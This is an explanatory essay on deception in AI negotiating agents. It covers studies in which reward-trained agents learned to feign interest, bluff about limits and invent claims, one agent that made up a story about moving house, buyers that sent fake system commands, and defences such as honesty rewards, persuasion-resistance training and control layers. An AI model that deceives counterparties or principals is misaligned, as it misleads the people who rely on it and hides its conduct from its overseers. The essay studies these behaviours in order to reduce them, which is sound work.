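An agent can learn to tell honest sellers from lying ones only if some cue distinguishes them, such as an earlier offer that contradicts the seller's claim, and if using that cue earns the agent more. If honest and lying sellers behave identically, the agent can learn only how much to trust sellers on average, however long it trains.

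The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained met some of these requirements. Its sellers had a reason to exaggerate their costs, and believing the exaggerations would have lowered its score. Its $25 bid for the cologne suggests that it may well have learned to discount claims about minimum prices. It had no opportunity to learn about hidden faults, because the goods had none and faults would not have affected the score.

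The one-sided buyers in the other experiment already knew the seller's limit, so they had nothing to gain from suspicion. The self-play results are harder to explain, because those buyers faced misleading sellers and did not always know the sellers' limits. Perhaps the bland messages hardly affected the outcome. If offers determined the price, a buyer that doubted every message would have earned no more than one that believed them all, so the reward would not have made buyers more or less trusting.

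### Learning to ignore talk

An agent can also avoid being fooled by ignoring messages. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents that could propose how to divide some goods. The agents could also send symbols, a form of cheap talk, which had no meaning at the start and committed nobody to anything.

Self-interested agents learned to negotiate fairly through proposals but not to use the symbols effectively, while agents rewarded for the pair's joint result did learn to use them. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) links this to Crawford and Sobel's analysis of cheap talk and mentions similar failures among self-interested agents in another kind of game.

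The self-interested agents had in effect reached the babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and recipients ignore them. Training had given the agents no reason to act on a counterparty's messages, so a deceiver couldn't have exploited them through words, even though they had no concept of deception.

Cao and colleagues gave their agents symbols that meant nothing, so the agents didn't have to learn to ignore them. A language model, by contrast, already understands a seller's sentences and has learned to respond to them helpfully. Training for profit would have to weaken that habit, and 60 steps may leave much of it in place. The buyer in the cologne negotiation had clearly read the seller's message, because it paid exactly the false minimum the seller gave.

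Ignoring the seller's messages is a reasonable defence when the two sides are only negotiating the price of a standard product. A buyer that knows the range of market prices for rice can do well by watching the seller's offers. But some messages contain information that offers don't. If an honest seller mentions that the rice got damp in storage, a buyer that has learned to ignore messages will still pay $1.50 for it.

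## Ethical judgement in agents rewarded for the deal

Suppose a buyer's agent asks the seller whether the rice has ever been wet, is told "never", and then finds a warehouse record showing that it was. The agent could challenge the seller, which takes little effort and lets a seller who made an honest mistake correct it. It could walk away, or tell its principal, who may want to stop dealing with this seller. It could report the seller to whoever runs the market, which would protect other buyers but harm an innocent seller if the record is wrong. It could also lie in return, perhaps by inventing a cheaper offer from another stall.

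The right response depends on the lie. Few buyers would report a seller for claiming a minimum of $1.70 when the true figure was $1.20, and some people would say the seller had done nothing wrong.

### Bluffs, lies and fraud

Albert Carr defended bluffing in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article. He argued that business has the ethics of a game, and that people who refuse to play by its rules put themselves at a serious disadvantage. As the extracts in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* show, his model was poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing, even against a friend.

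American lawyers work under a narrower version of this idea. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material facts, according to a comment to the rule discussed in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”*.

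ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game* describes how the association's ethics committee applied the rule in 2006. A lawyer may play down a client's willingness to compromise, but may not tell a union that a benefit would cost the employer $100 per employee when it would cost $20. By the same reasoning, a rice seller's lawyer could say "my client wants $1.70" but not "my client paid $1.70" if the client paid $1.20, even though both statements might raise the price by the same amount.

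The case against bluffing is that a seller who misstates its minimum wants the buyer to believe something false and to pay more as a result. That is a large part of what makes other lies wrong, and it holds even if bluffing is widespread. Carr's defenders can rightly reply that a bluff needn't exploit ignorance, since poker players know the rules and still lose money to bluffs. But poker players have agreed to play, while a shopper dealing with a company's agent may not know that bluffing is expected, or may assume that software reports its limits accurately. *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* points out that the comment to Rule 4.1 doesn't say where to find the accepted conventions, or whether both sides must share them.

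Even lawyers' rules differ. Minnesota's version, *Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, forbids any knowingly false statement of fact, even an immaterial one, and its commentary warns that misleading half-truths can count as misrepresentation. But the rule doesn't generally require a lawyer to volunteer facts to the other side.

The exemption for bluffing doesn't cover lies about the condition of the goods, which can leave the buyer worse off than if there were no deal.

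### A reward made only of points

A reward based only on price ignores these distinctions, so a developer who wanted the agent to observe them would have to add terms to the score:

score = share of the surplus − a × (false claims about limits) − b × (false claims about the goods)

Carr's followers would set *a* to zero, and people who regard a bluff as an ordinary lie would set it higher. The two groups could agree on a large *b*. Training for profit alone sets both *a* and *b* to zero.

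In *Deal or No Deal?*, an early study of such a reward, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook had agents divide books, hats and balls with a partner. The whole collection was worth ten points to each side, but the two sides valued the items differently and saw only their own values. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Some then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator and learned from the points they won. Some also planned ahead by drafting ten possible messages before each turn, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sending the message with the best expected score.

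Lewis and colleagues found cases in which an agent feigned interest in an item it didn't value so that it could later give the item up as a "compromise". Suppose the agent values a book at 4 points, each of two hats at 3, and three balls at nothing. Its partner values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. If the agent admits that it doesn't want the balls, the partner may take them and insist on a hat as well, which leaves the agent with 7 points. If the agent demands the balls and then reluctantly hands them over, the partner may give up the book and both hats in return, and the agent gets all 10.

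Nobody programmed this trick. The people in the training data were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would rarely deceive, but one searching for high scores would do so whenever it seemed likely to raise its score. Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents had "learnt to deceive". They also say that deceit requires guessing what the other side believes, and it is less clear that the agents did this. The planning method predicted the partner's words and the final split. An agent could have learned that early demands for balls tend to precede good deals, without representing anyone's beliefs.

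The agent with both the extra training and the planning beat the imitator by 8.3 points to 4.2. It beat people by only 4.6 to 4.2, and 57% of its negotiations with them ended in agreement, compared with 77% of the imitator's.

Researchers still train agents on this game with the same kind of reward. In *IB-RL* (2026), an agent's score depends only on the points it receives, and its instructions advise it to "concede low-value items strategically".

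### Rewarding accurate beliefs

To penalise deception, a developer first has to measure it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure what the listener ends up believing. In one of their four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house with five features, such as whether it has a garage. A language model reads the conversation and estimates the buyer's belief about each feature. The researchers then calculate what they call belief misalignment:

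misalignment = (buyer's total error at the end − buyer's total error at the start) ÷ number of seller's messages

Suppose the house has no garage, and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one, so the buyer's error is 0.5. The seller writes, "You'll never have trouble parking here," which may be true of the street outside. If the buyer's belief in a garage rises to 90%, the error rises to 0.9. The measure detects a misleading but true statement that a count of false statements would miss. Saying nothing leaves the error at 0.5, and saying "there's no garage" reduces it to nearly zero.

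However, true statements can offset lies in this formula. Suppose a seller makes the buyer's estimates less accurate by 0.4 on each of two features and more accurate by 0.4 on each of the other three. The total error falls by 0.4, so that seller scores better than one who said nothing, even if the two lies were about the roof and the foundations.

Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for three measures based on a model's judgement of each message. A cruder measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in either direction reached 0.74. With only 60 conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

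Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26% of their turns without being instructed to. They also argue that training a model to be an assistant makes it more deceptive in strategic tasks. In the house task, misalignment rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the larger of two Llama models after such training. They make the same claim about the game with books, hats and balls, but their figures for Llama don't support it. The smaller model's misalignment fell from 0.33 to 0.16, and the larger one's stayed at 0.31.

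The researchers then trained the smaller model, in its version without assistant training, to sell the house more honestly. Their method can reward both persuading the buyer and keeping misalignment low, though the label of the most successful run suggests that it rewarded low misalignment alone. These are some of the results:

| Seller | Task score | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
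| Small model, assistant version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Large assistant told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Small model tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Small model with the honesty reward | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report 77.6% less deception in the last row than in the assistant version. Compared with the model they started from, the reduction is about 74%. The task score fell by nearly a quarter, although they report no significant sacrifice in task performance. If the averages come from all 2,400 or so test conversations, a drop of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tuning on filtered conversations removed about 40% of the misalignment and left the score unchanged.

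A buyer who needs a garage should skip a house without one, but the seller's score presumably counts that as a failure. The fall from 0.52 to 0.40 therefore includes both sales the seller lost needlessly and visits that buyers were right to skip.

The buyers in these conversations were naive and had not been told to suspect anything. The same lie would change a sceptical buyer's beliefs less, so the seller would lose less by telling it. A seller trained against sceptics might learn that it loses almost nothing by lying to them. Abdulhai and colleagues also trained these sellers only on the house task, so it is unknown whether the honesty would carry over to haggling over a price.

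To use this reward in price bargaining, a developer would have to decide whether to include the seller's minimum price in the list of facts. If it is included, the reward penalises bluffing about it. If it isn't, the agent can bluff about it and get a perfect score for honesty. Either way, the developer would take a side in the dispute over Carr's argument before the agent negotiates.

### What people tell their agents to do

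Principals can also ask their agents to deceive. The sellers in the used-car trials followed instructions to hide the failing transmission, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that most models deceived more when asked to.

In the three studies in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020), Mell, Lucas and their colleagues asked people which of 17 tactics they would allow an agent to use for them. People rated each tactic from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Withholding information, such as hiding one's bottom line, averaged between 5.1 and 5.2. Misrepresentation, such as exaggerating one's alternatives or misstating one's goals as the Facebook agents did, averaged between 3.5 and 3.8. Strategic displays of anger, disgust or disappointment averaged between 3.2 and 3.7.

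Carr's argument depends on negotiators accepting bluffing as part of the game. These ratings show that they readily accept concealment but are much less comfortable with active misrepresentation, including some of the posturing about one's position that the lawyers' convention tolerates. The ratings are not conclusive, because the questionnaire has no item that explicitly describes a false statement of one's limit.

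People were also somewhat more willing to deceive through an agent than in person. Among 741 people who imagined an important negotiation, such as buying a home, those programming an agent rated the deceptive tactics 4.17 on average, compared with 3.86 among those negotiating for themselves. A follow-up with 173 people found a difference of similar size, but the sample was small enough that it could have been chance. Earlier research by Celso de Melo and colleagues had instead found that people acted more fairly through an agent than directly.

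One hard negotiation can change these instructions. Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), had people fill in the questionnaire before and after bargaining with a program for ten minutes. Some programs opened with extreme demands and conceded slowly, while others made fair offers throughout. Some were polite and others were rude. One answered "Your offer sucks!" with "Well, so does your face!" None of the programs lied, and all answered questions about their preferences honestly.

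People's average rating for misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 after they faced a tough program and went from 3.96 to 3.84 after they faced a fair one. Rudeness made no reliable difference. The 2020 paper reports the same experiment as its third study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In its separate tests for all the deceptive tactics combined, the rise after tough bargaining, from 4.10 to 4.32, was not statistically significant, but the fall after fair bargaining, from 4.30 to 3.99, was. The evidence that fairness reduces people's general willingness to deceive is therefore a little stronger than the evidence that toughness increases it.

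If toughness has this effect, the response is misdirected. The tough programs had deceived nobody, and the people who negotiated with them were writing instructions for use against other counterparties. An agent that followed those instructions would lie to its next counterparty because the person who wrote them had earlier faced an honest but stubborn one.

### Answering a deceiver

A model might also retaliate without being told to. The bargaining experiments described so far provide little direct evidence about this, because they mostly measured prices, votes and decisions to leave. The closest evidence is that the untrained seller's honesty score fell slightly in some conditions when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only the buyer. The seller may have been answering bluffs with bluffs, but it may also have been reacting to lower bids. A proper test would run matched negotiations with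 identical offers, let the agent catch a lie in half of them, and count how often it challenges the counterparty, leaves, warns its principal, complains to the marketplace or lies itself.

More is known about S#, a much simpler kind of agent that Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built for *Cooperating with machines*. S# is an algorithm that plays the same game with one partner many times. Before each round, both players can exchange non-binding messages from a fixed list. S# chooses among a set of strategies, and its messages describe the one it is following. When it proposes that both sides cooperate, it normally then cooperates. In GovCIO Media's *No Lie*, Crandall describes S# as "programmed to not lie" and says that about half of the human players lied at some point.

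Some of S#'s strategies respond to a betrayal with a limited punishment. Suppose two players earn 3 points each in a round when both cooperate and 1 each when both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5. The partner cheats once and gets 5 instead of 3. S# announces that it will punish the partner, then cheats too, so the partner earns only 1 point a round. After one round of punishment, the partner has 6 points, the same as if it had cooperated throughout. After two, it has 7 instead of 9. The betrayal has now left the partner worse off, so S# says it forgives the partner and offers to cooperate again. S# also gives less weight to the proposals of a partner who keeps breaking them.

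In the last of three studies, 66 people played three such games. Messages doubled the proportion of rounds in which both sides cooperated, whether people were playing each other or S#. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have nearly matched them if they had kept their promises and continued cooperating once they started. S# seems to rely on its messages, since *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports that it often fails to win people's cooperation without them.

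Agents can also win cooperation without being perfectly honest. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played similar games with language-model agents. Only agents with a "fair" persona won as much cooperation as people did, and those agents occasionally broke their promises. Agents with a purely cooperative persona won less.

The players in S#'s games could see all the payoffs, so nobody could hide a price limit or a defect in the goods. The lies that mattered were broken promises, which the partner's next move exposed. S# has no way to assess whether a seller is telling the truth when he says, "I can't take less than $1.70."

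### A learned rule or a judgement

An agent can refuse to lie without being able to recognise lies. The honest house seller learned how its own messages affect a trusting buyer, but its reward gave it no reason to question what the buyer said. S# has both abilities in a limited form, but they come from separate parts of the program. An early version described its plans to its partner but couldn't respond to the partner's messages. An agent can also suspect deception and still lie. The buyer in the cologne negotiation appeared to doubt the seller's stated minimum, then lied about its own limit.

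S# and the house seller were honest because of choices their developers made. That may be enough for many purposes, since a principal can predict a fixed rule more easily than an agent that weighs up every lie. But neither agent had to decide whether a particular falsehood was serious. S# applies the same calculation to every betrayal, and the house seller's reward weighted a missing garage and a rotten roof equally.

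Researchers could look for judgement by varying the kind of lie while keeping its cost the same. In one negotiation, a buyer's agent would discover that a lie about the seller's minimum price was about to cost it 30 cents. In another, it would discover that the seller had concealed damp that made the rice worth 30 cents less. An agent that has only learned to react to lies would respond to both in the same way. One with some judgement might keep haggling over the false minimum, but demand an explanation for the damp and warn its principal. The researchers would then give the same agent the damp rice to sell and see whether it mentions the damp when a buyer asks.

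## Making agents warier, and what wariness costs

Suppose a purchasing agent deals with 1,000 sellers, 10% of whom are deceptive. A detector flags 70% of the deceptive sellers and 20% of the honest ones, and the agent refuses every flagged seller. An honest deal earns the principal $10, and a deceptive one costs the principal $30.

1. The detector flags 70 of the 100 deceptive sellers. Refusing them saves 70 × $30 = $2,100.
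2. It also flags 180 of the 900 honest sellers. Refusing them gives up 180 × $10 = $1,800.
3. Overall, the agent gains $2,100 − $1,800 = $300.

If only 5% of sellers are deceptive, the same detector flags 35 of the 50 deceivers, which saves $1,050. It also flags 190 of the 950 honest sellers, which gives up $1,900. The agent ends up $850 worse off than if it had trusted everybody.

Refusing a flagged seller pays only if the chance of deception is above one in four, the point at which 0.25 × $30 = 0.75 × $10. In the first market, 70 of the 250 flagged sellers are deceptive, or 28%. In the second, 35 of 225 are, or 16%. Repeating the calculation for other markets shows that the agent should follow this detector when between about 9% and 47% of all sellers are deceptive. Below that range it does better to trust everyone, and above it even unflagged sellers are too risky.

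The agent could check the flagged sellers instead of refusing them. If a check costs $2 and always reveals the truth, the agent gains $2,100 − $500 = $1,600 in the first market and $1,050 − $450 = $600 in the second. A detector may therefore be useful for choosing which sellers to check even if it is too inaccurate to justify refusing the sellers it flags.

An agent rarely knows what share of its counterparties deceive, and experiments have found very different rates of deception. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents chose among four rooms. Three rooms held food, which was worth most to an agent that had a room to itself, and agents in the fourth lost a point. One agent secretly knew which room was bad. It deceived the others in 6% to 100% of games, depending on its model. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents with no instructions about deception had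 deception rates above 84%.

These figures don't predict how often commercial agents will deceive, because Casey and colleagues counted silence as deception and told agents to maximise their scores. The rates also changed with small details of the game. When the researchers told everyone that one agent knew the bad room, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to zero, and rates collapsed for five of the other seven models. But the informed agent made a false statement in 42 of 392 games, up from one, and in most of these it denied knowing anything. A buyer who tells a car dealer "I know you serviced this car last month" may likewise hear either the truth or an outright lie.

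### Doubting an honest warning

The room game also suggests how much harm misplaced suspicion can do. In the 79 games where the informed agent was honest, 44% of the agents that questioned its warning entered the bad room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. Casey and colleagues checked whether the doubters were just agents already headed to the bad room under an earlier plan, and found that they weren't. Doubt may not have caused all of the harm, though, because a vague warning could be both harder to believe and harder to follow.

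The wording of a warning seems to affect whether agents believe it. The researchers made a Qwen model more honest in two ways, and both versions behaved honestly in more than 90% of games. When the first version wrote fairly long warnings, 4% of listeners voiced doubts, compared with 37% when the second wrote single-line warnings. At least one listener entered the bad room in 22% of the second version's games and in none of the first's. An honest seller who writes tersely might similarly lose a sale because a wary buyer doubts them.

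### Practising against deceivers

A developer can make an agent warier by training it against counterparties that deceive it, but the agent may learn to resist only the tricks used in training. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained held firm against unfamiliar sellers that begged or insulted it, but those sellers had no instructions to lie.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller trained against that same buyer, which had learned to bluff about its budget. The researchers then tested the seller with more buyers at once, a wider range of budgets and no rule about opening offers. The test buyers came from three stages of one training run, so they had all learned from the same reward. This is a fair test of whether the seller can handle a somewhat different haggler, but it doesn't show how the seller would handle another kind of deception, such as a forged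 invoice.

Some indirect evidence suggests that resistance is a general trait. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency-care conversations and found that models gave in to five kinds of pressure at nearly the same rate, between 35% and 39%. If one weakness explains all five results, training against one tactic could help with the others. But those rates are averages over several models, and individual models can differ. When Long and colleagues tried different moods on sellers' agents, some models gave way to anger and others to sadness. None of these studies trained a bargaining agent on one kind of lie and tested it on another, so it is still unknown whether training against one kind helps with others.

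Deceivers can also adapt to warier targets. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes persuaders rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. Those trained against a neutral listener used false information at a rate of 0.73, compared with nearly 1 for those trained against a stubborn listener. In one set of tests with stubborn listeners, the average number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Stubbornness didn't protect the listener for long, since one persuader raised its average effect on the listener's belief from 0.37 to 0.86. If buyers' agents become harder to convince and sellers' developers retrain their own agents in response, buyers may face more lies.

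Miceli-Barone and colleagues want developers to make negotiating agents less deceptive by changing their rewards or training them against deception before release. A buyer can't impose this on another company's agent, but if enough developers did it, the share of deceivers would fall. The detector in the opening example would then lose $850 instead of earning $300, so buyers would have to become more trusting to benefit from the change.

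### Learning when to give way

Training an agent only to resist persuasion can also make it reject the truth. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to teach models both to resist and to accept persuasion through debates about trivia. At each turn, a model wrote several possible replies, some yielding and some resisting, and the debate continued separately from each. The researchers scored each reply by the number of correct answers in it and in everything that followed. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message, balancing cases where the model should resist with cases where it should yield.

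They tested the models on new debates, in half of which the other speaker was right. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training ruined this model's ability to accept corrections and didn't help it keep right answers, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. The same training helped two smaller models keep their right answers but made them much worse at accepting corrections.

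The balanced training carried over to at least one unfamiliar challenge. When somebody merely asked "Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced model's stayed at 73%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what led a smaller balanced model to switch answers. It switched when it assigned a high probability to the other answer and a low probability to its own, and the speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. This works well for trivia questions. In a negotiation, it would help a buyer reject an absurd market price, but it would not help the buyer detect a plausible lie about what a particular seller paid.

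Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with three rounds of persuasion and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Some tested professional knowledge, and others asked for the safe response to a sensitive request. The model was Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Knowledge: gave up right answers | Knowledge: accepted corrections | Safety: gave up right answers | Safety: accepted corrections |
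|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Instruction to be critical | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training worked well on the safety questions, but on the knowledge questions the model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its right answers. The knowledge result is probably the better guide to bargaining, because a model may be able to recognise an unsafe answer by its general character, but checking a claim about the price of a used gearbox requires knowledge of that specific fact.

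When persuaders simply repeated a wrong answer, smaller open models gave up the right one 76% of the time. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites similar research in which repeated exposure to the same false information moved models away from what they had known. A seller's agent can easily repeat a false cost figure in every message.

A second model that hasn't taken part in the negotiation might resist this better, so a developer could send it disputed claims to check. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were generally easier to persuade during a conversation than when they judged the competing answers as a neutral evaluator. The second model would still have to judge claims by their plausibility, and neither this approach nor the training has been tested on counterparties who profit from being believed.

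### Checks that replace judgement

A buyer who can check the goods doesn't need to judge whether the seller is telling the truth. In the used-car example, replacing the failing transmission would cost $6,000. If an inspection costs $150 and always finds the fault, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of a fault is above 2.5%, because 0.025 × $6,000 = $150. The buyer's agent needs only a rough idea of how often such cars have this fault. It can ignore the seller's tone, but it must refuse to buy before the inspection, however urgent the seller says the sale is.

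A warranty makes the seller pay if their claim turns out to be false. Suppose a transmission repair costs $6,000, and the buyer offers an extra $100 for a promise to cover any such repair in the first six months. If a sound car has a 1% chance of failing in that time, the promise costs an honest seller $60 on average, leaving a gain of $40. A seller who knows the transmission will fail would lose $5,900. Turning down the $100 is therefore a bad sign, although a cautious private seller might do so because they don't know the car's condition. The promise is worthless if the seller can't pay or can't be found. A deposit avoids that problem. Deception fell when Lei and colleagues let sellers in their simulated market back their claims with a deposit.

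Escrow protects against broken promises. The buyer pays a third party, who releases the money to the seller only when the goods arrive. A rice seller who promises two bags tomorrow for $2.00 today then gains nothing by disappearing. Escrow doesn't help if a fault appears after the third party has released the money, and the third party needs a way to handle buyers who falsely claim that the goods never arrived.

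Signed credentials guard against false claims of authority. A laboratory that has tested a batch of rice can sign its report digitally, using a key that only the laboratory holds. Anyone can then use a matching public key to confirm that the laboratory signed exactly that text. A restaurant could not fake a signed award, and a counterparty could not fake a signed instruction from the agent's operator. Ordinary software should check the signature, because a language model might accept a message that merely claims to have a valid one. A valid signature doesn't prove that the laboratory was right or that the bag on sale came from the batch it tested.

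These checks cost money, and a $150 inspection isn't worthwhile for a $2.00 bag of rice. They can also exclude honest people. A small farmer who can't afford laboratory tests loses sales when buyers insist on them, as the 180 honest sellers did in the opening example.

### Limits the model can't change

A principal can also limit what an agent can agree to, even if someone persuades it to agree to more. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, put a program between a seller's agent and the market. The program checked the agent's proposed actions against the seller's rules before they took effect. The seller's minimum was $90 and the buyer's maximum was $120. The researchers wrote 50 manipulative buyers, including buyers who invented personal crises, fished for bank details or sent fake system commands.

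They compared several kinds of control:

| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 98% | 2% |
| Price minimum only | 42% | 50% |
| Program that blocks violations | 0% | 62% |
| Program that blocks and corrects them | 0% | 94% |

Telling the agent the rules had no effect. A minimum price helped but left many violations, probably because two of the five types of buyer wanted data, refunds or account details instead of a lower price. Blocking every violation made the agent safe but lost many deals. The full program replaced a forbidden offer with the nearest permitted one, so an offer of $85 became $90 and the negotiation continued.

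This protection may have reduced the seller's profit. The seller's reward was its margin above $90, minus a small charge for each round. With the full program, the average reward fell from 26.95 to 18.39 for GPT-5.4 and from 22.71 to 18.24 for Gemini 3.1, but rose slightly for Qwen 3.5. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower rewards to the removal of gains inflated by rule-breaking. The correction rule may also have contributed, because a sale at exactly $90 earns no margin. Shi and colleagues warn that a clever buyer could work out the limit and hold the price there, though they didn't test this. A developer could make this harder by having the program repeat the agent's last acceptable offer instead of naming the limit.

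A price ceiling protects a buyer in the same way and has the same weakness, since a lying seller can still push the price of rice up to a $2.00 ceiling. A ceiling set for dry rice also doesn't stop the agent from overpaying for damp rice. The principal can lower the ceiling, but then the agent will miss more good deals. If sellers' minimums are spread evenly between $1.20 and $2.10, a ceiling of $1.80 rules out a third of the sellers.

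The principal could instead keep the ceiling at $2.00 and require approval for any price above $1.80. Shi and colleagues designed a program that can refer difficult cases to a person, but in their tests it corrected the price automatically, so the results don't show how well human approval works.

### Deals that looked fair

Anthropic's Project Deal gives some idea of what people would notice when asked to approve a deal, though it studied agents of unequal ability, not deception. In the market where the 69 employees' belongings actually changed hands, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals. Anthropic also ran three simulated copies. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

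Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices than Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

People didn't clearly notice a difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

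Nobody approved any deals during the experiment. People gave these ratings afterwards and weren't told to look for bad prices, but the results suggest that many of them would have approved the $38 bike. A liar who costs a principal two or three dollars leaves the same kind of evidence as a weak agent, a slightly worse price that looks reasonable on its own. The principal would be more likely to notice if the approval request included recent prices for similar goods.

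Approval should work better when the principal knows something the agent doesn't. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and he could easily have stopped that purchase. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home. Its principal could have corrected that before anyone relied on it.

### What each remedy leaves open

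| Remedy | Most useful against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Practice against deceivers | Pressure and familiar tricks | New kinds of lie, and harms missing from the reward |
| Balanced persuasion training | Claims that conflict with what the model knows | Plausible lies about private facts, and evasion |
| Inspection and warranties | Hidden defects, whether the seller lied, paltered or kept quiet | Bluffs about price limits |
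| Escrow | Broken promises to deliver or pay | Faults that appear later |
| Signed credentials | False authority and disguised instructions | Mistaken or dishonest issuers |
| Price limits | Any trick that pushes the price past the limit | Overpaying within the limit, and hidden defects |
| Approval by the principal | Unsuitable purchases and unusual requests | Poor prices that look normal |

The remedies are weakest against the most common lie in this kind of bargaining, a false claim about a price limit. An inspector can examine a transmission but can't determine the lowest price its owner would accept. An invoice might prove what a seller paid for rice, but the seller could still be willing to sell at a loss to clear the stall. The buyer's agent can instead ask a second seller for a price. If that seller offers the same rice for $1.50, the agent can turn down the first seller's $1.70 without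 finding out whether that was really the lowest price the first seller would accept.
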